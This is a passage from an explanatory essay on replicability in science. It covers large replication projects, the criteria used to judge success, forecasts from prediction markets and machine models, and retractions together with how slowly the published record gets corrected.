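One more study can greatly change the chance that a finding is true. A significant finding from the field above has a 64% chance of being true. With 64% as the prior in the same formula, a significant result from an unbiased replication with 80% power raises that chance to 97%, while a failed replication lowers it to 27%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) make this case in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times had replicated consistently.

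To estimate how often a field's findings replicate, researchers have to avoid choosing papers they already doubt. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes how 270 contributors repeated 100 psychology studies. Teams could choose only from a short list of 2008 articles from three leading journals, and the organisers added more when the remaining articles were hard to match with teams. Teams normally repeated the last experiment in an article, since the first is often preliminary, and decided in advance which key result to test. But few teams took on studies that needed brain scanners, macaques or other scarce resources. SCORE had the same difficulty. It made 1,500 papers eligible, mostly chosen at random, but teams began work on only 198 and finished 164.

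Choosing the sample size is difficult because researchers usually base it on the published effect, which is probably too large. A replication with a 90% chance of detecting the published effect has only a 37% chance of detecting one half that size, and would need four times as many participants to get back to 90%. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015* (Camerer and colleagues, 2018) allowed for this by using samples about five times as large as those in the original studies, on average.

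Replicators also need help from the original authors, who know details that the paper leaves out. In both psychology and SCORE, teams asked the authors for their materials and invited them to comment on the plan before registering it publicly. In laboratory biology, a replication may not happen without this help. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 well-known papers but repeated only 50, from 23 papers. The data needed to calculate the original effect sizes were public for only four of the 193 experiments.

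A good replication doesn't have to copy every detail of the original. SCORE's organisers give the example of a 2009 study of American politics that showed people something about President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, sitting presidents or leaders in general, and the paper may not specify this.

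### What counts as success

Suppose a trial found that a drug lowers pain by 10 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from 2.2 to 17.8. A large replication then finds a benefit of 4 points (interval 1.1 to 6.9), and a small one finds 3 points (interval −4.8 to 10.8). Three common criteria for success lead to different conclusions about these replications. The last two columns of the table show how often the replications in the two large projects succeeded by each criterion.

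| Criterion | Large replication | Small replication | Open Science Collaboration | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replication is significant in the original direction | Succeeds | Fails | 36% | 49% |
| The original estimate lies inside the replication's interval | Fails | Succeeds | 47% | 29% |
| The two studies combined are significant | Succeeds | Succeeds | 68% | 75% |

SCORE's papers look more replicable than the psychology studies by the first criterion but less replicable by the second. A likely reason is that SCORE's replications were larger, with a median of 545 participants or other units, compared with around 70 in psychology. A larger sample gives a narrower interval, so the replication reaches significance more easily, but the interval is less likely to include an exaggerated original estimate. A precise replication can therefore fail the second criterion when a less precise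 one would pass. Lakens (2016) thinks that using this criterion in the psychology project was probably a mistake, since the resulting number is "basically impossible to interpret".

The third criterion is lenient because the combined result includes the original study, which was already significant. If selective publication inflated the original result, it inflates the combined one too.

SCORE's thirteen criteria for replication success gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. When researchers were asked whether they thought a result had replicated, they almost always based their judgment on statistical significance. Significance is a reasonable test of whether an effect exists if the replication was large, but a reader who wants to know how big the effect is will learn more from the replication's own estimate than from any verdict of success or failure.

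### What the large projects found

Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics for *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), then repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*.

Two projects have repeated experiments in laboratory biology. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of repeating 50 cancer experiments. Some experiments contained several effects, so the paper assesses 158 effects, 136 of which were positive in the original studies. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2025) describes how 56 laboratories in Brazil repeated experiments from the country's own biomedical research. The experiments used three common methods, which measure cell survival, gene activity and anxiety in rodents.

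| Project | Successful replications | Size of the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 35 of 97 significant findings (36%) | Average correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.20 |
| Economics experiments, 2016 | 11 of 18 (61%) | About two thirds of the original, on average |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 13 of 21 (62%) | About half the original, on average |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 39 of 97 positive effects (40%) by at least three of five criteria | Median 85% smaller |
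| Brazilian biomedicine, 2025 | 15–45% of 47 experiments, depending on the criterion | Originals 60% larger (median) |
| SCORE, 2026 | 49% of 164 papers | Median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10 |

The success rates are hard to compare because the projects chose papers differently and didn't all use the same criteria. But in every project the replications found clearly smaller effects than the original studies, as one would expect if journals select for significant results.

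A success rate is not the share of findings that are true. If a share *t* of the original effects are real and the replications have power *P* to detect them, the expected success rate is about

*tP* + 0.025(1 − *t*)

where 0.025 is the chance that an effect that doesn't exist comes out significant in the original direction. In psychology, the average power to detect the published effects was 92%. If the real effects were as large as published, a success rate of 36% would mean that about 38% of them were real. But if the real effects were only half as large, power would fall to about 39%, and the same success rate would mean that about 92% were real.

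The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. If nearly all the effects had been real but small, most of the failed replications would have come fairly close to significance. The Open Science Collaboration found that the p-values of its failed replications were spread widely, with only a slight excess of low ones. SCORE's replications were much more powerful, but they could still miss real effects that were smaller than published. A study with SCORE's median power of 99.6% to detect the published effect has about a 64% chance of detecting one half as large.

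Features of the original papers partly predicted which results would fail to replicate. In psychology, 63% of findings with an original p-value below .001 replicated, compared with 18% of those above .04. Half the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. Surprising results replicated less often, as did claims that one factor changes the effect of another. The original team's expertise and the finding's importance were poor predictors. SCORE found no clear differences between disciplines. Its success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but it completed replications of only 13 education papers.

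These rates may not hold for newer papers. SCORE covered papers from 2009 to 2018, and the Center for Open Science says in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that reforms since then may have improved matters.

A field would not necessarily be better off if everything replicated, because researchers who test only safe ideas will rarely be wrong but will rarely discover much. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares laboratory cancer research to a diagnostic test that picks out treatments worth trying in patients. The replications suggest that many of the treatments it picks don't work, but judging the test also requires knowing how many good treatments it discards.

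### Did the replications cause the failures?

A failed replication may be the replicators' fault. In Brazil, an independent committee accepted only 96 of the 143 replications as valid. Even a well-run replication may differ from the original in a way that affects the result. The sharpest dispute about this concerns the psychology project.

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, argue that the data in the paper they criticize are consistent with psychology being highly replicable. They point to replications that differed considerably from the original studies. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

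Gilbert and colleagues estimated the effect of such changes using Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories had repeated the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result as if it were the original and checked how often the others fell inside its confidence interval, which happened 65.5% of the time. On that basis, about 34 of the 100 psychology replications would have failed even if every original effect were real. They add that Many Labs had a success rate of 85% when it pooled all the laboratories, but would have reported only 34% using single replications.

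Members of the psychology project replied in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016). Their best argument is that if random differences between laboratories caused the failures, replications should find larger effects than the originals about as often as smaller ones, as they did in the Many Labs comparison. But 83% of the psychology replications found a smaller effect, and only 5% had an interval entirely above the original estimate. Anderson and colleagues also point out that Many Labs picked its studies ad hoc. A similar project, Many Labs 3, replicated only 30% of the findings it tested, despite very large samples.

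Differences from the original studies that tend to weaken an effect could still explain why so many replications failed. Gilbert and colleagues found some evidence of this. Before each replication, the project had asked the original authors to endorse the plan, and 69% did. Endorsed replications succeeded 59.7% of the time and the others only 15.4%.

That gap is large, but the original authors may also have withheld endorsement because they doubted their own result. Most of the authors who didn't endorse a plan had not replied. Ratings of how closely each replication resembled the original were almost unrelated to whether the replication reached significance (*r* = 0.015). Gilbert and colleagues cite six altered studies. The original authors had recommended or endorsed the changes in three of them, and a fourth replicated successfully.

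Anderson and colleagues proposed a direct test: revise the disputed plans until the original authors approved, then run them again. Ebersole and colleagues later did something close to this in *Many Labs 5* (2020). For ten of the psychology studies whose authors had raised concerns, they had experts review new plans and ran the old and new versions side by side in several laboratories. The new versions produced effects about as small as the old ones, so poor copying doesn't seem to explain most of the failures, at least in those ten cases.

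Settings may still matter for some findings. In SCORE, the replications of almost 10% of papers had statistically significant results in a pattern opposite to the original. If those effects didn't exist, chance would produce this only about 2.5% of the time. Some may be real effects that reverse in a different population or period, though errors in either study could also be responsible.

Another objection is that the projects mostly repeated positive results. Results chosen for being high tend to be lower the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. SCORE acknowledges that this explains some of the decline it found. But 90% of the claims in its papers were significant anyway, so the replicators' own selection can have added only a little. Most of the selection happened before publication, and it affects anyone who reads the journals.

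Even a successful replication can repeat a measurement fault, if both teams use the same flawed questionnaire.

### A retracted paper about replicability

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, November 2023) reported a much more encouraging result. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and then repeated one another's work. They used large samples, registered their studies in advance and shared their methods in detail. The replications were significant 86% of the time, and the effects hardly shrank. The paper presented this as evidence that careful practices make findings replicable.

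The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after other researchers had questioned how the team arrived at its main claim. The paper stated that the team had registered its analyses in advance, but they had not registered the one behind the headline result. The project had originally set out to test whether effects decline as researchers keep repeating them. One of the journal's concerns was that people who already knew the data had chosen the outcomes and analyses. The authors agreed that the statement about registration was wrong and called it an honest mistake, but they disputed other criticisms.

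The authors included Leif Nelson, who had helped write *False-Positive Psychology*, and Brian Nosek, who had led the psychology replications and later worked on SCORE. They knew the dangers of flexible analysis well, but the paper still passed review with a false statement that a referee could have caught by checking it against the public registration.

Nobody showed that the data were wrong, so the 16 effects may still be real despite the retraction. But the study could not have established its main claim even with a perfect registration, because all four laboratories used the recommended practices and there was no comparison group. The laboratories may have replicated one another's findings so often because of those practices, or because they had chosen effects that were easy to replicate.

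## Forecasting which findings will hold

A replication can take months of work and hundreds of participants. If experts could tell from the paper alone whether a replication would succeed, they could save much of that effort. To test this, researchers have asked people to predict the results of replications before anyone ran them. This is a cleaner test of judgement than most described so far, because the forecasters see roughly what a referee sees and their predictions can later be checked against the results.

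Even a perfect judge of papers would make some wrong forecasts, because replications with 90% power still miss one real effect in ten.

### Surveys and prediction markets

The simplest method is a survey, in which each person gives a probability that the finding will replicate and the organisers average the answers. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks replication is 70% likely has reason to buy at 60 cents, for an expected profit of 10 cents. Buying pushes the price up, so the organisers can read the final price as the group's forecast.

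A market with few traders may have nobody willing to sell. Organisers therefore often use a program that always offers to trade and sets the price by a formula:

price = 1 / (1 + e^(−*n*/*b*))

Here *n* is the number of "replicates" contracts sold minus the number of "fails" contracts sold, and a larger *b* makes the price move more slowly. The price starts at 50 cents. If *b* is 10, five purchases of "replicates" raise it to 62 cents.

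Traders who are more confident can bet more, which helps if their confidence is justified. They can also see the price and learn from other people's trades, but some may follow the crowd.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose somebody makes three forecasts:

| Finding | Forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Replicates | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| B | 60% | Fails | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
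| C | 20% | Fails | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

If any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", two of the three forecasts are right, an accuracy of 67%. The Brier score is the average squared error, here 0.41 / 3, or 0.137. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who gave 55%, 60% and 45% would also be right about two of the three, but would have a Brier score of 0.255.

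Accuracy means little without the base rate. If 90% of a field's findings replicated, someone who had read none of the papers could be right 90% of the time by always predicting success. A third measure, the AUC, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen finding that replicated received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that failed, so random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5.

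### How well people forecast

Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran the first of these markets alongside the Open Science Collaboration's psychology replications. The markets correctly predicted 71% of 41 outcomes. Only 16 of the findings replicated, so always predicting failure would have been right 61% of the time. A survey of the participants before trading was right 58% of the time.

Camerer and colleagues ran prediction markets with both of their replication projects. In the 2016 economics project, every price ended above 50 cents, so the markets predicted that all 18 findings would replicate, but only 11 did. The markets for the *Nature* and *Science* experiments did much better. Times Higher Education's *Betting scientists correctly predict reproducibility of papers* reports that 206 researchers took part and that the markets predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes correctly.

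Because these samples are small, *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pools the three with a fourth project, Many Labs 2. The markets predicted 73% of the 103 outcomes correctly, and the surveys slightly fewer. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, a shorter account of the pooled data, reports correlations above 0.5 between forecasts and outcomes.

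People with little expertise can predict with some accuracy which findings will replicate. Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, or 67% when the researchers also told them how strong the original evidence was.

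The table compares these results with the two sets of human forecasts from SCORE.

| Forecasters | Findings | Accuracy | Always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology markets, 2015 | 41 | 71% | 61% |
| Economics markets, 2016 | 18 | 61% | 61% |
| *Nature* and *Science* markets, 2018 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Markets from four projects, pooled | 103 | 73% | Just over 50% |
| Laypeople | 27 | 59% | At least 52% |
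| Laypeople told the strength of the evidence | 27 | 67% | At least 52% |
| SCORE markets | 37 | 73% | At least 51% |
| SCORE discussion groups | 37 | 68% | At least 51% |

The "at least" figures are the lowest possible for that number of findings, because when the number is odd, one answer must be right more than half the time.

### What SCORE found about human forecasts

SCORE had two teams of human forecasters. Replication Markets used surveys and markets with prizes, while repliCATS had small groups read a paper, make private estimates, discuss them and revise them. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, report that the two teams assessed 3,000 papers and that both methods had a median AUC of 0.76 when the forecasts were checked against 37 replications.

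The markets were 73% accurate and the groups 68%, a difference of only two findings out of 37. That difference is too small to justify preferring either method, since sampling error alone gives the markets' figure a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

The Center for Open Science announced higher figures, 76% and 78%, which were the best results from several ways of turning people's answers into forecasts. The repliCATS team tested 38 ways of combining its participants' judgements, according to *repliCATS-SCORE*, a description of its data. Choosing the best of many methods after the outcomes are known exaggerates accuracy for the same reason that trying several analyses produces false findings. The medians are a better guide to how accurate new forecasts would be.

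SCORE's human forecasts were about as accurate as the earlier ones, even though its papers covered many more fields and included observational studies. That is encouraging, but researchers chose which studies to replicate partly by how feasible they were, so nobody knows how accurate the forecasts were for studies that would be hard to repeat.

### Why the machine forecasts disappointed

Computers can assess thousands of papers far more cheaply than people can. Before SCORE's results were published, researchers had trained models on past replication outcomes and reported accuracies of roughly 65–78%. But Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that SCORE's three machine methods failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

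One reason may be that few replication outcomes were available when the teams built these systems, so the teams designed the systems to predict human experts' judgements instead. The systems matched those judgements modestly well. But a system that imperfectly copies experts who are right about 70% of the time will be less accurate than they are unless it also learns something they missed.

The earlier results may also have been too optimistic. Researchers usually tested those models on studies from the same few projects that supplied the training data, mostly psychology and economics experiments. A model can do well on such a test by learning the differences between those projects, such as the lower success rate in social psychology. This knowledge may not help with a paper on criminology. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* found duplicate papers in the training data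 of one prominent model and found that its predictions tracked the authors' writing style.

Forecasting is also harder when the base rate is near one half. A model that has learned only that most findings in its sample fail can look accurate if 61% of them do, as in the 2015 psychology markets. In SCORE, where about half the papers replicated, the same model would be right only about half the time.

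A small experiment from SCORE's Penn State team shows how a machine can be right more than half the time without distinguishing between papers. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained simple trading programs on 402 past replications and had them trade on 30 new claims in 2023. The programs used 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it was published. Their final prices were all between 61 and 76 cents, so they predicted that every claim would replicate. They were right about 17 of the 30 (57%).

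Chakravorti and colleagues also ran markets in which people traded alongside the programs, and argue that these mixed markets generally matched or beat the programs alone. Judged by their final prices, the mixed markets were right about 16 of the 30 claims, one fewer than the programs alone. Their Brier score works out slightly better, at 0.246 compared with 0.249 for the programs. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

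### A public competition

In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited outside teams to predict replication results with language models or any other automated method. It gave them past results for training and tested them on claims whose outcomes it had not yet published. Each team could enter several sets of forecasts, and the results below use each team's best set, so they somewhat overstate the teams' accuracy.

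| Round | Claims | Claims that replicated | Teams that beat a constant 50% | Success rate of the top-rated fifth | Success rate of the bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | About half |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) points out that giving every claim in the first round a 50% chance of replicating would have been cheaper and more accurate than using the teams' models. The teams could train on the first round's outcomes before the second, in which the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*. It adds that the best models now matched or beat earlier attempts to predict outcomes for the same claims, depending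 on the comparison.

The third round was less successful. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, from August 2026, explains the decline by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, and is highest when half the claims replicate. Miscalibration measures how far the forecasts are from the actual success rates. For example, if forecasters give a set of claims an 80% chance of replicating and only half do, the forecasts are badly calibrated. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from those that don't.

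Uncertainty hardly changed between rounds and resolution fell only modestly, so the main problem was probably calibration. The new claims came from a project on health behaviour, where fewer findings replicated than in the earlier rounds. If a team's forecasts were 10 points too high on average, that alone would add at least 0.01 to its score, enough to make a score of 0.245 worse than that of a constant 50% forecast. A forecaster who moves to a new field has to guess its base rate, and a small test gives little chance to discover that the guess was wrong.

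*Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* explains that the center wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone treats them as a practical way to assess research.

### Language models may know the answer

A language model asked to forecast a well-known replication may recall the result from its training data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that in any test on past events, the model may have seen the outcome in training or been given information from after the event. The psychology replications have been online since 2015, along with much commentary on which findings failed. Removing a paper's title and authors would not help much, because a model could recognise a famous experiment from its description.

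In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o and several smaller models answer as if they were participants in the original studies, then tested whether the answers showed the published effect. They did not ask the models for a forecast. The simulated participants seldom reproduced findings that had failed to replicate with real people, and reproduced some of those that had replicated. GPT-4o did no better than the smaller models. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

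This method doesn't rule out memorisation either. A model's training data may include how participants in an experiment are supposed to respond, or that they later failed to respond that way. The competition's unpublished outcomes provide a fairer test, but the organisers' results don't separate language models from other methods, so they don't show how well a current language model would forecast on its own.

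### Which cues help

The original p-value is probably the most useful single cue. In the psychology project, its correlation with replication success was −0.33, meaning that findings with lower p-values tended to replicate more often. Charles Twardy, the leader of Replication Markets, explains on his blog *Replication* that the team set each market's opening price from the p-value, using a simple rule that had been 60–70% accurate in the past. The pooled markets were right 73% of the time, so the traders' reading and expertise may have added only 3 to 13 percentage points. Twardy notes that the rule and the markets make different predictions, so combining them might do better than either alone.

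More surprising findings were also less likely to replicate in the same project, with a correlation of −0.24. This may explain how laypeople predicted replication better than chance, since they could judge whether a claim sounded plausible even if they knew nothing about the method.

Sample size was a weaker cue than one might expect. Studies with larger samples replicated slightly less often (a correlation of −0.15), probably because cognitive psychologists often test a few people many times each, which can give precise results from a small sample. Sample size is more informative when comparing studies with similar designs.

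A paper's wording may also help predict whether its findings will replicate. In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues analysed 299 replications and found that a paper's language predicted the outcome even after accounting for many features of the study and its authors. But a vague description does not make an effect false, and authors could easily learn to write in whatever style a forecasting program scores highly, while faking a large sample without inventing data would be much harder.

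None of these cues is strong. Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* that SCORE's human and machine forecasts had a median correlation of 0.23 with replication outcomes, ranging from −0.10 to 0.47. For yes-or-no forecasts, if half the forecasts and half the outcomes are positive, accuracy is (1 + *r*)/2, so a correlation of 0.23 means being right about 62% of the time, and 0.47 about 74%.

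### Citation counts

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared papers from the psychology project and the two Camerer projects. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, even though many readers treat citations as a sign that a finding is sound. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure.

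Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and referees accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. That would fit the evidence that surprising results, which also attract attention, replicate less often. But their data cannot show what the referees were thinking, and they compared a small number of papers whose citation counts vary enormously. Other researchers have found that papers that failed to replicate spread through the literature about as quickly as those that replicated.

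Neither of the two findings supports treating a high citation count as a sign that a result will hold, though they differ on whether it is a bad sign or no sign at all. Referees' scores at NeurIPS barely predicted how often accepted papers were cited, so referees and citing authors may both be poor guides to which results will hold, for different reasons.

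## Correcting the record

When a reader finds a flaw in a published paper, only the journal can attach a notice to the paper, and it often depends on the authors or their employer for evidence. Until the journal acts, other researchers may go on using the result.

### From complaint to notice

Suppose a biologist notices that a paper uses one photograph for two different experiments. She can ask the authors about it, comment on PubPeer or send the journal a letter. The editor then asks the authors for an explanation and the original images. If their answer suggests misconduct, the editor asks their employer to investigate. Finally, the editor decides whether to publish a notice.

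The Committee on Publication Ethics, an association that advises editors, recommends a correction when only a small part of a paper has problems. It recommends a retraction when the flaws are serious enough that they might affect the conclusions, according to STAT's *Mistakes happen in research papers. But corrections often don't* (2023). An expression of concern warns readers that a paper may be unreliable, often while an inquiry continues.

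| Step | Who controls it | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to the journal | The editor | The editor declines it, or it waits months for referees |
| Questions to the authors | The authors | They don't reply, or no longer have the data |
| Journal inquiry | The editor and publisher, sometimes with lawyers | They decide to do nothing, or have no time |
| Institutional investigation | The authors' employer | It is slow or secret, or the employer fears for its reputation |
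| Notice | The editor and publisher | The authors object, or nobody posts it |

Even an author who reports a problem may not get a correction. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist who later became president of Stanford University, contacted *Cell* in 2015 about images in a 1999 paper, and its editors decided no action was needed. In 2016 *Science* agreed to correct two of his papers from 2001 but never did. The journal told STAT it could not find out why, because it keeps emails for only five years. Both journals published expressions of concern only after the allegations had become public and Stanford had announced an investigation.

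Outside critics can wait a long time too. In The Jakarta Post's *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (2026), researchers describe challenging two environmental papers. Their rebuttal of a paper on palm oil was still under review after nearly a year. Their correction to a *Nature* paper on rubber plantations took almost two years to appear, and by then the original had been cited 98 times. The researchers' account is not independent, since they are a party to both disputes, but the delays would matter even if their criticisms were wrong.

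Authors seldom initiate retractions of their own papers. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, examined 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found that journals had initiated 85% of the retractions and authors only 9%. Many authors fear that a retraction will make them look dishonest, even if they made an innocent mistake.

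### How many retractions, and how late

The Retraction Watch database listed more than 63,000 retracted articles by February 2026, according to the German technical university TUHH (2026). Retractions peaked in 2023 at more than 10,000, partly because of Hindawi's mass retractions. UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions* reports more than 5,000 retractions in 2025 and an average delay of almost 2.4 years. Journals have retracted less than 0.22% of the articles published in any one year.

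In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, the classic source on the causes of retraction, Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) studied 2,047 retracted papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They attributed 697 retractions to fabrication or falsification, 192 to suspected fabrication or falsification, and 437 to scientific error. Papers were retracted an average of 32.9 months after publication, with averages of 46.8 months for proven misconduct and 26.0 months for error. *Retractions in Rheumatology*, which covers papers retracted up to 2023, reports a smaller gap, with medians of 18 months for misconduct and 13 for data errors.

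Retractions for misconduct may take longer because misconduct is harder to prove. Serial offenders also raise the average, since investigators who uncover one fraud often go back through the person's older work. In the data that Steen and colleagues collected, authors with more than five retractions had an average delay of 52 months, compared with 28 for everyone else.

These averages make correction look faster than it is, because recent papers have had little time to be retracted. Suppose journals retract half of all seriously flawed papers after one year and the other half after nine, for an average of five. Someone who looks only at papers published three years ago will find just the early retractions and calculate an average of one year.

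This effect can easily look like progress. In *Retractions in cancer research*, the average delay before retraction was almost 24 years for papers published before 1995, 7.3 years for those from 1995 to 2004, and 2.3 years for those from 2005 to 2014. But the search took place in about 2015, so no paper in the last group could have had a delay of much more than ten years. Steen and colleagues also found much shorter delays for recently published papers, but when they grouped the papers by year of retraction instead, the average rose slightly, from 29.6 months for retractions before 2003 to 33.8 months for later ones.

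They tried to account for future retractions. From past delays, they estimated that 35% of eventual retractions happen within a year of publication and 83% within five years. They then estimated the eventual total by dividing the number of retractions so far by the share expected by that point. For papers published in 2010, that was 151 / 0.684, or about 221. However, they assumed that every retraction comes within 16.7 years, and Lesné's paper took 18. The Jakarta Post mentions a *Nature* paper that took 22 years and had nearly 4,500 citations by then.

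The average delays also leave out flaws that nobody finds or that journals never act on. Bik and colleagues found duplicated images in 3.8% of biomedical papers, and at least half of those papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation. So at least 1.9% of papers showed signs of manipulation through image duplication alone, almost nine times the highest retraction rate for any year.

*Retraction data are still useless* (2026) goes further and compares the retraction rate with estimates that 40% to 80% of published work is unreliable. That comparison is less fair to journals, because many unreliable findings come from chance or small samples, and a journal would not normally retract an honest study because a later one disagreed with it.

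A rising number of retractions is therefore poor evidence that research is getting worse. Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, found that many more journals had begun to issue retractions, while the number per retracting journal had not grown. That analysis predates the mass retractions of paper-mill articles, which probably reflect some growth in fraud. But editorial policy still strongly affects retraction rates. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds* reports that publishers' rates differ by two orders of magnitude, and the researcher behind the analysis attributes this partly to how hard publishers look for problems and how willing they are to act on them.

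### Citations after a retraction or a failed replication

In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) traced citations to 7,813 retracted biomedical papers. In articles with freely available full text, they found 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited one of these papers after the year it was retracted. Only 722 of these passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

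Retraction may still reduce citations. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study of 250 retracted papers, 96% of which had fewer citations after retraction than in an equal period before it. Citations to most papers fall eventually, though, so the retraction may not have caused all of the drop. In *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, about 30% of the papers studied had more citations after retraction than before.

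Some authors probably don't know that a paper they cite has been retracted. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that about 82% of the official versions were clearly labelled as retracted. Copies in university archives may not have the label, and a file downloaded before the retraction won't have it. About 56% of the retractions in the study came with little or no explanation, so even a reader who sees the label may not know which results are wrong.

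Papers that fail to replicate usually aren't labelled as such. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 such papers and estimated that the published failure was associated with 14% fewer citations on average, an effect that grew over time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had found that papers that failed to replicate remained more cited than papers that replicated. Both findings could be right, because a paper that starts well ahead can lose 14% of its citations and stay ahead, and a loss of that size is hard to detect in a small sample.

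Where a rebuttal appears, and how the original authors respond, may affect whether readers accept it. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* reports how strongly people said they would still believe a finding after contradictory evidence appeared. The average rating was 58.6 if another journal published the evidence and the original authors did not acknowledge it. It was 41.3 if the original journal published the evidence, 20.8 if the authors acknowledged it, and 13.9 if both happened. These were imagined cases, and people may react differently to a finding they have relied on. But if the pattern holds, authors' reluctance to admit errors does more damage than journals' reluctance to print criticism.

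### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Retracted trials can affect patients through systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines. Xu and colleagues found that 312 of the 1,330 retracted trials they studied had supplied data to 847 reviews. They recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses (pooled results of several trials) from these reviews, leaving out the retracted trials. The pooled effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%, and changed in size by more than half in 15.7%.

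Before he began hunting for false data, Carlisle led a review of drugs for nausea after surgery. It pooled 19 trials and found that patients who took droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick than those who took granisetron (95% confidence interval 5% to 77%). Journals have since retracted 16 of the 19 trials. The remaining three show no clear difference, with a 6% lower risk on droperidol and a confidence interval from 33% lower to 33% higher.

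Some of these changes would happen even if the removed trials were sound, because a smaller set of trials gives a less certain result. Meta-analyses with few trials changed most often. Removing sound trials of similar size for comparison would show how much of the change came from bad data rather than from having less data.

Xu and colleagues also found 157 guidelines and similar documents that drew on the 68 most seriously affected reviews. These documents did not necessarily give bad advice. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery, for example, cited Carlisle's review but did not use its comparison of droperidol with granisetron.

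Of the 847 reviews, 38% came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of the trials in them, so their authors could have avoided the problem by checking each trial's status. The other 62% could only be corrected later, and this seems to be rare. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a figure of 5% of reviews corrected after a retraction.

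### Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine

In February 1998, *The Lancet* published a paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, mostly autism. In eight cases, parents or a doctor had linked the start of the child's behavioural symptoms to the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they had not proved a connection, but he told journalists that he favoured separate vaccines. Vaccination rates in Britain fell over the following years.

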